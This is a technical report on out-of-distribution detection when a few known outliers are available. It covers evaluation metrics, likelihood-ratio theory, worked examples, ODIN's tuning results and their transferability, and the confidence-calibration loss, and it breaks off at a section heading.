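# Out-of-distribution detection with a small set of known outliers: methods, assumptions and evidence

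## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with and without known outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give one of those ten labels to a street map or a chest X-ray, often with a high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for, and a plain classifier will match it to one of the signs it was trained on.

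In-distribution data, or inliers, come from the same distribution as the model's ordinary training data, while outliers come from a different one. Outliers vary widely in how hard they are to detect. For an animal classifier, a photograph of an unknown species is a near outlier because it shares lighting, texture and composition with the known classes, while random noise is a far outlier.

A detector gives each input a score, which here is high for familiar inputs, and rejects any input that scores below a threshold. The system can then pass the rejected input to a person or, in the case of a car, slow down. An alternative is to add a "none of these" class to the classifier, but *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) points out that the model would have to become much more complex to capture the diversity of such a class. The paper recommends first checking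 whether the system can process an input at all, and only then using the prediction.

Several research communities have worked on this problem under different names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on some of a dataset's classes and treating the rest as unknown, novelty detection as the extreme case with a single known class, and anomaly detection as allowing for a few abnormal examples in the training data. The methods overlap heavily, and this section draws on all of these fields.

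### Measuring a detector

A hypothetical dataset has twenty inliers and five outliers. Nineteen of the inliers have scores from 0.80 to 0.98 in steps of 0.01, and the twentieth scores 0.40. The outliers score 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.905.

FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of inliers, so lower is better. Here a threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen out of twenty inliers and one of the five outliers, so FPR95 is 20%.

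AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random inlier scores higher than a random outlier. It needs no threshold. In the example, all twenty inliers score higher than each of the outliers at 0.20 and 0.30, nineteen score higher than each of those at 0.50 and 0.60, and eight score higher than the one at 0.905. The inlier therefore scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, an AUROC of 86%. An uninformative score gets 50%.

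Papers differ on which class they count as positive. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses outliers, so its false-positive rate is the share of inliers that the detector flags while catching 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention. Neither metric accounts for how rare outliers are, which can matter most in practice. If one input in a thousand is an outlier and the detector accepts 95% of inliers, it raises about fifty false alarms for every outlier present.

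### The softmax baseline

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, a score that every classifier already produces. The last layer of a classification network outputs one number per class, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing exp(z_i) for each class i by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. The score is the largest of these probabilities. With outputs of 5, 1 and 0 it is 0.98, and with 2, 1 and 0 it is 0.67.

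*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a classifier's maximum predicted probability as a detection score and showed that it can detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is a poor measure of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average maximum probability of 91%, but it generally gave real digits higher probabilities, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC for telling test images from photographs of scenes was 95%.

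Results were much weaker for near outliers. With a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text, the baseline scored 80% at distinguishing newspaper words from tweets, but only 61% at distinguishing them from weblog sentences, which are closer in style to newswire. These 2016 results from small networks are now of historical interest, but the baseline is still a natural first comparison because it uses no outliers and has nothing to tune.

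The same score also detects the classifier's own mistakes, separating right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%. A low score can therefore come from an ambiguous picture of a known class as easily as from an unknown class. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they detected outliers and by how well they located the classifier's avoidable error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones.

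### The best test depends on the outliers

If the density of inliers, p_in(x), and the density of outliers, p_out(x), are both known, the best possible detector rejects an input x whenever the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a threshold. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics.

Suppose the detector may reject 5% of inliers. Rejecting a small region around x uses up part of that 5% in proportion to p_in(x) and catches outliers in proportion to p_out(x). The detector therefore catches the most outliers if it rejects the regions with the highest ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) first and continues until it has rejected 5% of inliers. The same holds for any other percentage, so no other score can beat this ratio on AUROC or FPR95, as Paplhám and colleagues note.

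Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, derive the same rule from Bayes' theorem. If a share α of all inputs are outliers and R is the outlier-to-inlier likelihood ratio at x, the probability that x is an outlier is αR/(αR + 1 − α), which rises with R. Changing α therefore changes the threshold on R but not the ranking of inputs.

The awkward part is p_out. Inliers are plentiful, so p_in can at least in principle be estimated. Nobody has a sample of everything else.

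### A worked example in one dimension

In a simple example, each input is a single number and inliers follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Before deployment, a developer has some labelled outliers, called tuning outliers, that follow N(4,1). The likelihood ratio of tuning outliers to inliers is exp(4x − 8), which increases with x, so the best detector for these outliers rejects large values. To accept 95% of inliers, it accepts x up to 1.645. It then also accepts 0.9% of tuning outliers, which is a low FPR95, and its AUROC is 99.8%.

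Now suppose the test outliers, meaning those met in use, follow N(−4,1). They lie far to the left, and the rule accepts nearly all of them. AUROC drops to 0.2%, much worse than guessing, because the score ranks these outliers as more familiar than the inliers.

A developer with no outliers would probably pick the symmetric rule, which accepts x between −1.96 and 1.96. This rule also accepts 95% of inliers and misses 2.1% of outliers on either side. The table adds two more kinds of test outlier.

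| Test outliers | Missed when accepting x ≤ 1.645 | Missed when accepting \|x\| ≤ 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| N(4,1), same as the tuning outliers | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| N(2,1), same side but nearer | 36% | 48% |
| N(−4,1), opposite side | practically 100% | 2.1% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the mean is 2 and the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which also rises with x, so the one-sided rule remains the best one, with the same cut-off. The same holds for any positive mean. Tuning outliers therefore need not match the test outliers exactly; in this example, the two means only need to have the same sign. If the mean can have either sign, no rule is best for all cases. This is the general situation because, as *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) explains, when a hypothesis contains unknown parameters, the optimal test statistic usually depends on the values assumed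 for them.

The last row adapts an example from Zhang and Wischik, in which the outliers cluster tightly around the centre of the inlier distribution. The symmetric rule accepts them all because inliers are densest there. The best rule against these outliers rejects only values within 0.063 of zero. It catches practically all of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of inliers, but there would be no reason to choose it without having seen some of the outliers.

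The symmetric rule also depends on an assumption about the outliers. It is the best rule when they are split evenly between N(4,1) and N(−4,1), and it is a sensible choice if one expects outliers on both sides.

### What unsupervised detection assumes instead

Unsupervised detection uses no outliers at any stage, including the choice of hyperparameters, though it may use the class labels of in-distribution data. It still needs a substitute for p_out. In their 2020 review, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues observe that well-known methods such as kernel density estimation implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole input space. With p_out constant, the likelihood ratio depends on p_in alone, so the detector rejects points of low density. For N(0,1), this gives the symmetric rule, which rejects x when |x| is large.

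Density has performed poorly at detecting unfamiliar images. Zhang and Wischik discuss a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that a generative model fitted to CIFAR-10 gave higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values and less variation, much like the narrow distribution in the last row of the table. Zhang and Wischik also show that classifier-based scores implicitly assume an outlier distribution, p_out. A detector that rejects inputs whose predicted class probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over many classes, is running a likelihood-ratio test against an outlier distribution proportional to p_in(x) multiplied by the exponential of that entropy. It is unclear what such outliers would look like, and Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on this.

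In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that no learner can do without assumptions. Their learner draws examples only from the inlier distribution and must succeed for every pair of inlier and outlier distributions in some collection. If the collection contains every pair whose two distributions do not overlap, no learner succeeds, even with no limit set in advance on the number of examples, because any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs.

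Detection becomes learnable under some restrictions on the collection. One is that a gap wider than some known distance τ always separates outliers from inliers, because the learner can then accept every point within τ of a training example and reject the rest. Another is that the densities are sufficiently smooth. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) derives conditions that any learnable detection problem must meet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do as well as they do because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. That is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

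### Where known outliers can enter

Known outliers give a detector a sample of anomalies to use instead of an assumption about what anomalies look like. Ruff and colleagues expect a more informed picture of the anomalies to improve detection if it matches the real ones. The difficulty is meeting that condition, and how much it matters depends on the stage at which the detector uses the outliers.

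The most limited use of known outliers is to choose hyperparameters, the few settings that training does not fix. ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline, uses them this way. Unrepresentative outliers can still do harm when there are few settings to choose. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the only setting is whether to threshold x or its absolute value. A developer who compares the two on outliers from N(4,1) finds that thresholding x misses 0.9% of them and thresholding the absolute value misses 2.1%. The developer therefore picks x, and the resulting detector misses outliers on the left.

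The developer can also add a term to the training loss that penalises the classifier for making confident predictions on outliers, or for placing them close to the inliers in its internal representation. The outliers then affect every weight of the network, and it is hard to predict how this changes the way the classifier handles inputs unlike them.

The developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate rejection model to tell inliers from outliers. This amounts to estimating the ratio of the outlier likelihood to the inlier likelihood. If the two samples are the same size and the rejection model gives x a probability c of being an outlier, the ratio is approximately c/(1 − c). *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses an estimate of this ratio to find unfamiliar regions of an image. It states that the training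 outliers are a proxy, since the true outlier distribution would have to cover every class absent from the training data.

A rejection model trained on known outliers can rate an unfamiliar input as less likely to be an outlier than a typical inlier. Suppose inliers follow N(0,1), known outliers follow N(4,1), and the model learns the ratio of the two densities perfectly. It gives a typical inlier at 0 about a 0.03% chance of being an outlier. At −4, which is as far from the inlier mean as 4 is, the chance is some ten million times smaller. A bigger sample of the same outliers would not help, because the model has already learned the ratio. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that a classifier relies on members of a class resembling one another, and anomalies need not.

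The last place known outliers can be used is in setting the threshold, where they are often unnecessary. To accept 95% of inliers, a developer can score 1,000 held-out inliers and set the threshold just above the fiftieth-lowest score. The thresholds 1.645 and 1.96 were both computed from the inlier distribution N(0,1) alone, and the tuning outliers were used only to choose a one-sided score.

The threshold that minimizes total errors depends on the outliers. With N(0,1) inliers and N(4,1) outliers in equal numbers, the best cut-off is x = 2, which rejects 2.3% of inliers and misses 2.3% of outliers. If outliers make up only 1% of inputs, the best cut-off rises to 3.15 and the detector misses about 20% of them. Choosing this threshold therefore requires guessing how common outliers will be and what they will look like.

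### Three uses of "semi-supervised"

Many methods that use a few known outliers are called "semi-supervised", a term the literature uses in at least three ways. Here, semi-supervised detection means detection that uses some labelled outliers before deployment, at any of the points just described.

Older papers on anomaly detection often use "semi-supervised" for methods that have labelled normal data but no labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the term has two meanings, and the 2020 review calls this usage confusing. This report calls such methods unsupervised. They include the softmax baseline, although its classifier needs a class label for every training image.

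In *STEP*, a 2021 method, "semi-supervised OOD detection" means detecting outliers using a few inliers with class labels and a large unlabelled collection that mixes inliers and outliers. None of the outliers are labelled, so this setting differs from one with a small set of known outliers.

Detection with known outliers can overlap with detection without them, because the training data may also contain unlabelled outliers. In *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detection, a supervision level of 10% means that a tenth of the anomalies in the training set are labelled and the rest of the training set is unlabelled. A method that treats unlabelled data as normal will therefore train on the other nine tenths of the anomalies as if they were inliers.

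## ODIN: tuning a detector on 1,000 outliers

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", uses known outliers only to set its two hyperparameters. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed it to work with an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Many later detectors also use a fixed formula with a few settings that the developer chooses by testing them on sample outliers.

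### From image to score

For an image x, ODIN divides each of the network's class outputs, f₁(x) to f_N(x), by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising T spreads the probabilities more evenly, and the largest one falls towards 1/N. The order of the classes stays the same, so the temperature doesn't change the predicted class, ŷ.

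Next, ODIN alters the image slightly. It computes the gradient of log S_ŷ with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the log of the top probability changes as each pixel value rises. It then moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T))

ODIN shifts each pixel slightly to raise the probability of the class the network already favours, so it needs no label. This reverses a well-known attack on classifiers, which shifts pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical shift (ε) of 0.0014 is about a third of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

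The altered image goes through the network again, and its largest probability at temperature T is the ODIN score. The detector accepts the input if this score exceeds a threshold δ. The classifier then labels the original image, so its predictions do not change. Once T and ε are fixed, δ is set so that the detector accepts 95% of inliers.

ODIN makes each prediction slower because it needs a forward pass, a backward pass for the gradient and a second forward pass. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) put the running time at three times the usual or more.

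### Why a high temperature helps

The top probability depends only on the gaps between the largest output and the others. Write Δ_i for the gap f_ŷ − f_i. Then S_ŷ = 1/Σ exp(−Δ_i/T), where the sum includes the top class itself, with a gap of zero. When T is large compared with the gaps, exp(−z) is close to 1 − z + z²/2, and the score becomes

S ≈ 1 / (N − (N−1)U₁/T + (N−1)U₂/(2T²))

Here U₁ is the mean gap between the top class and the other N − 1 classes, and U₂ is the mean squared gap. The score rises with U₁ − U₂/(2T).

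Liang and colleagues measured both quantities on a classifier for CIFAR-10. Inliers tended to have a larger U₁, probably because the network favours its top class more strongly on familiar images. Among images with the same U₁, inliers also tended to have a larger U₂. U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, so the inliers' outputs for the other classes were more spread out. On a photograph of a dog, for example, the output for "cat" was close to that for "dog", and the output for "truck" was far lower. An image from outside the training classes had one large output and the rest bunched together.

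A larger U₁ raises the score of inliers relative to outliers, and a larger U₂ lowers it. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a three-class classifier outputs 6 for dog, 4 for cat and −4 for truck on a photograph of a dog, and 4, 1 and 1 on an outlier.

| | Dog photograph | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 6, 4, −4 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Gaps to the top class | 2 and 10 | 3 and 3 |
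| Mean gap U₁ | 6 | 3 |
| Mean squared gap U₂ | 52 | 9 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| Score at T = 10 | 0.457 | 0.403 |
| Score at T = 1000 | 0.33467 | 0.33400 |

At T = 1, the outlier scores higher than the dog image. The dog image's softmax score depends mostly on the closest competing class, cat, whose logit is only 2 below dog's. Truck's logit is 10 below, which adds almost nothing to the score because exp(−10) is close to zero. At T = 10, the gap to truck affects the score, and the dog image scores higher than the outlier. At T = 1000, the scores differ by less than 0.001, but this doesn't harm detection, which depends only on how scores compare with one another and with the threshold.

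The expansion is accurate only at high temperatures, so it shows what the score becomes as T grows. At T = 1 it would give the dog a score of 1/43, but the true score is 0.881. The exact figures in the table are a better guide to what goes wrong at that temperature.

In the 2017 experiments, raising the temperature T above about 100 brought little further benefit. Liang and colleagues prove that, without the perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as T goes to infinity, because the ranking of images approaches the ranking by U₁, the mean gap between the largest logit and the others. Setting T to 1000 therefore amounts to scoring images by this mean gap.

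### Why a small perturbation helps

A first-order expansion also explains the change to the image:

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixel values. Each pixel value changes in the direction that raises the score, so it adds ε times the absolute value of its gradient. The score rises more for images where it is more sensitive to changes in the pixels.

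Liang and colleagues found that this sum was larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of their outliers, and that it tended to be larger for an inlier than for an outlier with the same softmax score. The perturbation can therefore separate images that get the same score with temperature scaling alone.

Suppose a second outlier has outputs of 7, 1 and 1. Its mean gap is 6, the same as the dog's, and at T = 1000 both images score 0.33467. Now suppose the absolute gradients of the mean gap add up to 1,500 for the dog and 500 for the outlier. With ε = 0.0014, the dog's mean gap rises by 2.1, to 8.1, and the outlier's rises by 0.7, to 6.7. The scores become 0.33513 and 0.33482, so a threshold between them separates the two images.

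Inliers had larger gradients than outliers in the particular networks and outlier sets observed, but this is not mathematically guaranteed. The perturbation would worsen detection of outliers with large gradients. A large ε also worsens detection, probably because the higher-order terms that the expansion ignores start to matter.

### How the authors tuned it

Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. The outliers came from seven datasets. Two contained photographs from TinyImageNet, which covers 200 classes of object, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels in one and shrunk to that size in the other. Two more contained cropped and shrunk scenes from LSUN. The remaining three were two sets of random noise and iSUN, another set of scenes.

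The ODIN paper held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset for tuning. It searched ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) and 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004, for 210 combinations. It kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the 1,000 images and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. Some of the best ε values it reports, such as 0.0005, are not on this grid, so the search must have been finer for some networks.

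The table gives the DenseNet's FPR95, in per cent, for the softmax baseline and then for ODIN. On CIFAR-10 the best temperature was always 1000.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10: baseline, ODIN | Best ε | CIFAR-100: baseline, ODIN | Best T and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7, 4.3 | 0.0014 | 67.8, 17.3 | 1000, 0.0020 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8, 7.5 | 0.0014 | 82.2, 44.3 | 1000, 0.0022 |
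| LSUN, cropped | 39.3, 8.7 | 0 | 69.4, 17.6 | 1000, 0.0038 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6, 3.8 | 0.0014 | 83.3, 44.0 | 1000, 0.0018 |
| iSUN | 37.2, 6.3 | 0.0014 | 84.8, 49.5 | 1000, 0.0020 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5, 0.0 | 0.0014 | 88.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.0024 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3, 0.0 | 0.0014 | 95.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.0028 |

The best-known result, in the top row, uses CIFAR-10 as the inliers and cropped TinyImageNet as the outliers. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%.

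In some cases, only one of the method's two parts produced the improvement. For cropped LSUN on CIFAR-10, the best ε was zero, so the drop from 39.3% to 8.7% came entirely from the temperature. For uniform noise on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1, so the drop from 88.3% to 0.5% came entirely from the perturbation.

Gains were smaller on the Wide ResNet, although it was the more accurate classifier. For cropped TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. On the resized version it fell from 45.6% to 25.5%, while AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. ODIN's parameters were tuned for FPR95, which can improve a lot at its single threshold even when the overall ranking improves little.

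This design favours ODIN in two ways. The tuning outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, which is the best case for any method tuned on known outliers. The grid also included T = 1 with ε = 0, which is the softmax baseline, so when tuning and test outliers match, the tuned detector can do worse than the baseline only through sampling error.

### Near outliers

ODIN added little when the outliers resembled the inliers. Liang and colleagues randomly split the classes of CIFAR-100 into 80 for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 as outliers (CIFAR-20). They also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images and a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images.

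| Inliers | Outliers | Network | FPR95: baseline, ODIN | AUROC: baseline, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | DenseNet | 84.1, 81.1 | 76.6, 77.8 |
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | Wide ResNet | 80.4, 78.3 | 79.2, 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 57.1, 47.2 | 89.0, 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 81.8, 81.4 | 76.1, 76.7 |

The same CIFAR-80 DenseNet did far better on cropped TinyImageNet, where ODIN cut FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%, so the classifier was not what limited ODIN on CIFAR-20. When ODIN was tuned for CIFAR-20, the best temperature was 1 on every network and the best ε was 0.0002 or less. These settings are almost the plain softmax baseline, so ODIN could add little to it.

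An apple from CIFAR-80 and a red pepper from CIFAR-20 illustrate the difficulty. The DenseNet produced very similar outputs for the two images, and in both cases the second and third largest outputs were close to the largest. ODIN relies on differences in the pattern of outputs and in the gradients. If these are similar for a pepper and an apple, rescaling the outputs cannot separate the two.

Liang and colleagues also measured the distance between datasets using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. The distance from CIFAR-80 was 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet, 0.095 for the resized version and 0.057 for CIFAR-20. Detection generally got harder as the distance shrank.

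### Does the choice of tuning outliers matter?

Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of outliers for tuning "appears to be unimportant". They based this on an experiment with CIFAR-10 as the inliers, in which they tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from one outlier dataset and tested it on 9,000 images from each of the others.

On the DenseNet, all seven tuning sets except cropped LSUN gave identical results. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. Its values differ slightly from the main results because they come from a separate run.

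| Test outliers | Softmax baseline | Tuned on cropped LSUN | Tuned on any other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

The identical results offer limited reassurance, because all six of those tuning sets led to the same settings, T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. Cropped LSUN led to T = 1000 and ε = 0, so the experiment on the DenseNet compared only two detectors. Each does worse than the other on some outliers. Tuning on cropped LSUN roughly doubles FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet, from 7.5% to 14.9%, and tuning on any of the other six sets raises FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%.

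The claim that ODIN beats the softmax baseline is reasonable, though, because every figure in the table is well below the baseline.

The Wide ResNet is a harder case because its best ε varied more between outlier datasets. On cropped LSUN, the baseline had an FPR95 of 35.0%. ODIN reduced this to 21.8% when tuned on cropped LSUN itself, but only to 31.3% when tuned on resized TinyImageNet. Nearly three quarters of the improvement was lost, even though both datasets consist of ordinary photographs.

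The transfer experiment included no near outliers and no CIFAR-100 classifier, the situations in which the best settings differ most. Tuning the CIFAR-80 DenseNet on CIFAR-20 gives T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is nearly the baseline detector, so most of the improvement on cropped TinyImageNet would probably be lost. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning on noise gives T = 1 and tuning on photographs gives T = 1000. The best ε can also change with the classifier when the outliers stay the same. For cropped LSUN, it was 0 with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and 0.0038, close to the top of the grid, with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. Settings tuned for one classifier may therefore be of little use for another, even with the same outliers.

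Macêdo and colleagues argue that access to outliers before deployment is unrealistic, and that tuning on them fits the detector to the kind used, so published results overstate how well it will detect unknown outliers. The Wide ResNet figures support the claim of overstatement, though ODIN kept some advantage over the baseline in that experiment. Later researchers tested ODIN on kinds of outlier absent from its tuning set, and others removed the need for outliers.

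Newer detectors have the same problem. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading methods on different outlier datasets and found that FPR95 varied enough to change which method performed best. Some methods are much more sensitive to the choice of tuning data than others. Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on Gaussian noise with tuning on inliers perturbed to mislead the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, a nearest-neighbour detector with one hyperparameter had an AUROC of 89.6% either way. VRA, which has three, had an AUROC of 71.8% after tuning on noise and 85.7% after tuning on perturbed inliers. The number of hyperparameters is only part of the explanation, since the AUROC of a detector with seven varied by about two points.

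### How many outliers are enough

Liang and colleagues also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 in steps of 200, using the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and testing on 8,000 outliers. FPR95 stabilized once the tuning set had more than about 1,000 images.

This is roughly what we would expect from sampling error. If a setting has a true FPR95 of 7.5%, an estimate from 200 outliers has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and an estimate from 1,000 has a standard error of 0.8 points. Two hundred images would therefore usually be enough to tell a setting with an FPR95 of 7.5% from one with 14.9%. They would often be too few to separate settings a point or two apart, but choosing the worse of those would raise FPR95 only slightly.

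A thousand images is a small set compared with the 50,000 used to train each classifier, but it is a lot if each one shows a rare disease or a fault that an engineer has to find by hand. More images also don't make up for using the wrong kind. For example, on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, even a very large sample of resized TinyImageNet would give a poor setting for cropped LSUN.

### ODIN today

ODIN's 2017 results were state of the art, but in recent comparisons it often loses to the softmax baseline. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 67.0% for ODIN and 52.6% for the baseline on near outliers over three benchmarks, and an AUROC of 81.0% for ODIN and 83.9% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100, *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports almost equal FPR95 across six outlier datasets, 58.5% for ODIN and 57.4% for the baseline.

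Results on other data vary a good deal. The FPR95 figures below, in per cent, come from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, and each is an average over five sets of mostly far outliers. The CelebA task is to classify hair colour in photographs of faces, and the Waterbirds task is to tell land birds from water birds.

| Classifier's data | Softmax baseline | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.9 | 51.6 |
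| CIFAR-100 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| CelebA | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Waterbirds | 50.9 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft models | 27.1 | 21.4 |

The networks, test outliers and tuning have all changed since 2017. Most recent comparisons follow a shared benchmark, and its current version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), keeps the outliers for training, tuning and testing separate. Its protocol for ODIN tests only eight combinations of temperature (1, 10, 100 or 1000) and ε (0.0014 or 0.0028), and chooses among them by AUROC instead of FPR95.

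For CIFAR-10, the tuning outliers come from TinyImageNet, which is also one of the two near-outlier test sets. On that test set, ODIN had an FPR95 of 75.4%, against 43.3% for the baseline, and a lower AUROC. Because the tuning and test images have the same source, a mismatch between them can hardly explain the result. The grid is a likelier cause. It leaves out ε = 0, so tuning can't select the softmax baseline, which was possible in 2017. Its smaller ε, 0.0014, is also above the range of 0 to 0.0011 that Liang and colleagues found best for photographs on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet.

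A variant called i-ODIN offers some support for this explanation. It perturbs only the most influential colour value instead of all of them, and it lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-10's near outliers from 76.2% to 55.8%. That is still worse than the baseline's 48.2%, so the size of the perturbation may be only part of the explanation.

Tuning by AUROC has its own drawback, because a detector with a good AUROC can still be useless at the threshold a developer picks. On Waterbirds, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the baseline on two outlier datasets, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, it accepted every outlier in both.

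Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 detectors, including ODIN, on 56 versions of one network, each trained with a different procedure to classify ImageNet, a large photograph collection. No detector was best on all of them. Newer methods that use the network's internal activations, such as SCALE, had the best average ranks, along with GRAM, a 2020 method based on statistics from many layers. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in AUROC to the pairing of detector and training procedure, far more than to either alone, so a detector's rank on one network is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

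They describe all 21 methods as needing no outlier samples, but they tuned any hyperparameters, including ODIN's, on a validation set that contained outliers.

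## Confidence calibration: training a classifier to be unsure on outliers

ODIN can only rescale what a finished classifier already computes. If the network responds to outliers much as it does to inliers, no choice of ODIN's settings will separate them. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds a term to the training loss that penalises confident predictions on outliers. It still scores inputs with the softmax baseline or ODIN.

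Training a classifier to be unsure on outliers requires outliers during training. "Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples" tries two sources of them, a real dataset of images unlike the classifier's normal training data and a second network that generates artificial outliers.

### The confidence loss

The loss has two parts:

loss = E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U‖P)]

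The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over inliers, where P(y|x) is the softmax probability of the correct class y. The second part is an average over outliers. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P is from U:

KL(U‖P) = Σ_y (1/K) log((1/K) / P(y|x))

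It is zero when every class gets 1/K, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero.

Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The top class contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.91), or −0.22, to the penalty. Each of the others contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01), or 0.23. The total is about 1.85 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. All of the penalty comes from the nine low-probability classes, and it rises steeply as their probabilities fall. With 0.9991 on one class and 0.0001 on each of the rest, it is 5.99 nats.

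Separating the logarithm gives a simpler form:

KL(U‖P) = −Σ_y (1/K) log P(y|x) − log K

The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and P. In the example it is 4.15, and subtracting log 10 (2.30) gives 1.85 again. Since log K does not depend on the network's weights, minimising the KL penalty is the same as minimising the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the cross-entropy form with large auxiliary outlier sets.

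The cross-entropy form also shows that the penalty is ordinary classification with an uninformative label. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, point out that giving each outlier a random class label would produce the same loss on average. Averaging over all the labels removes the noise from sampling them.

### What the trained classifier computes

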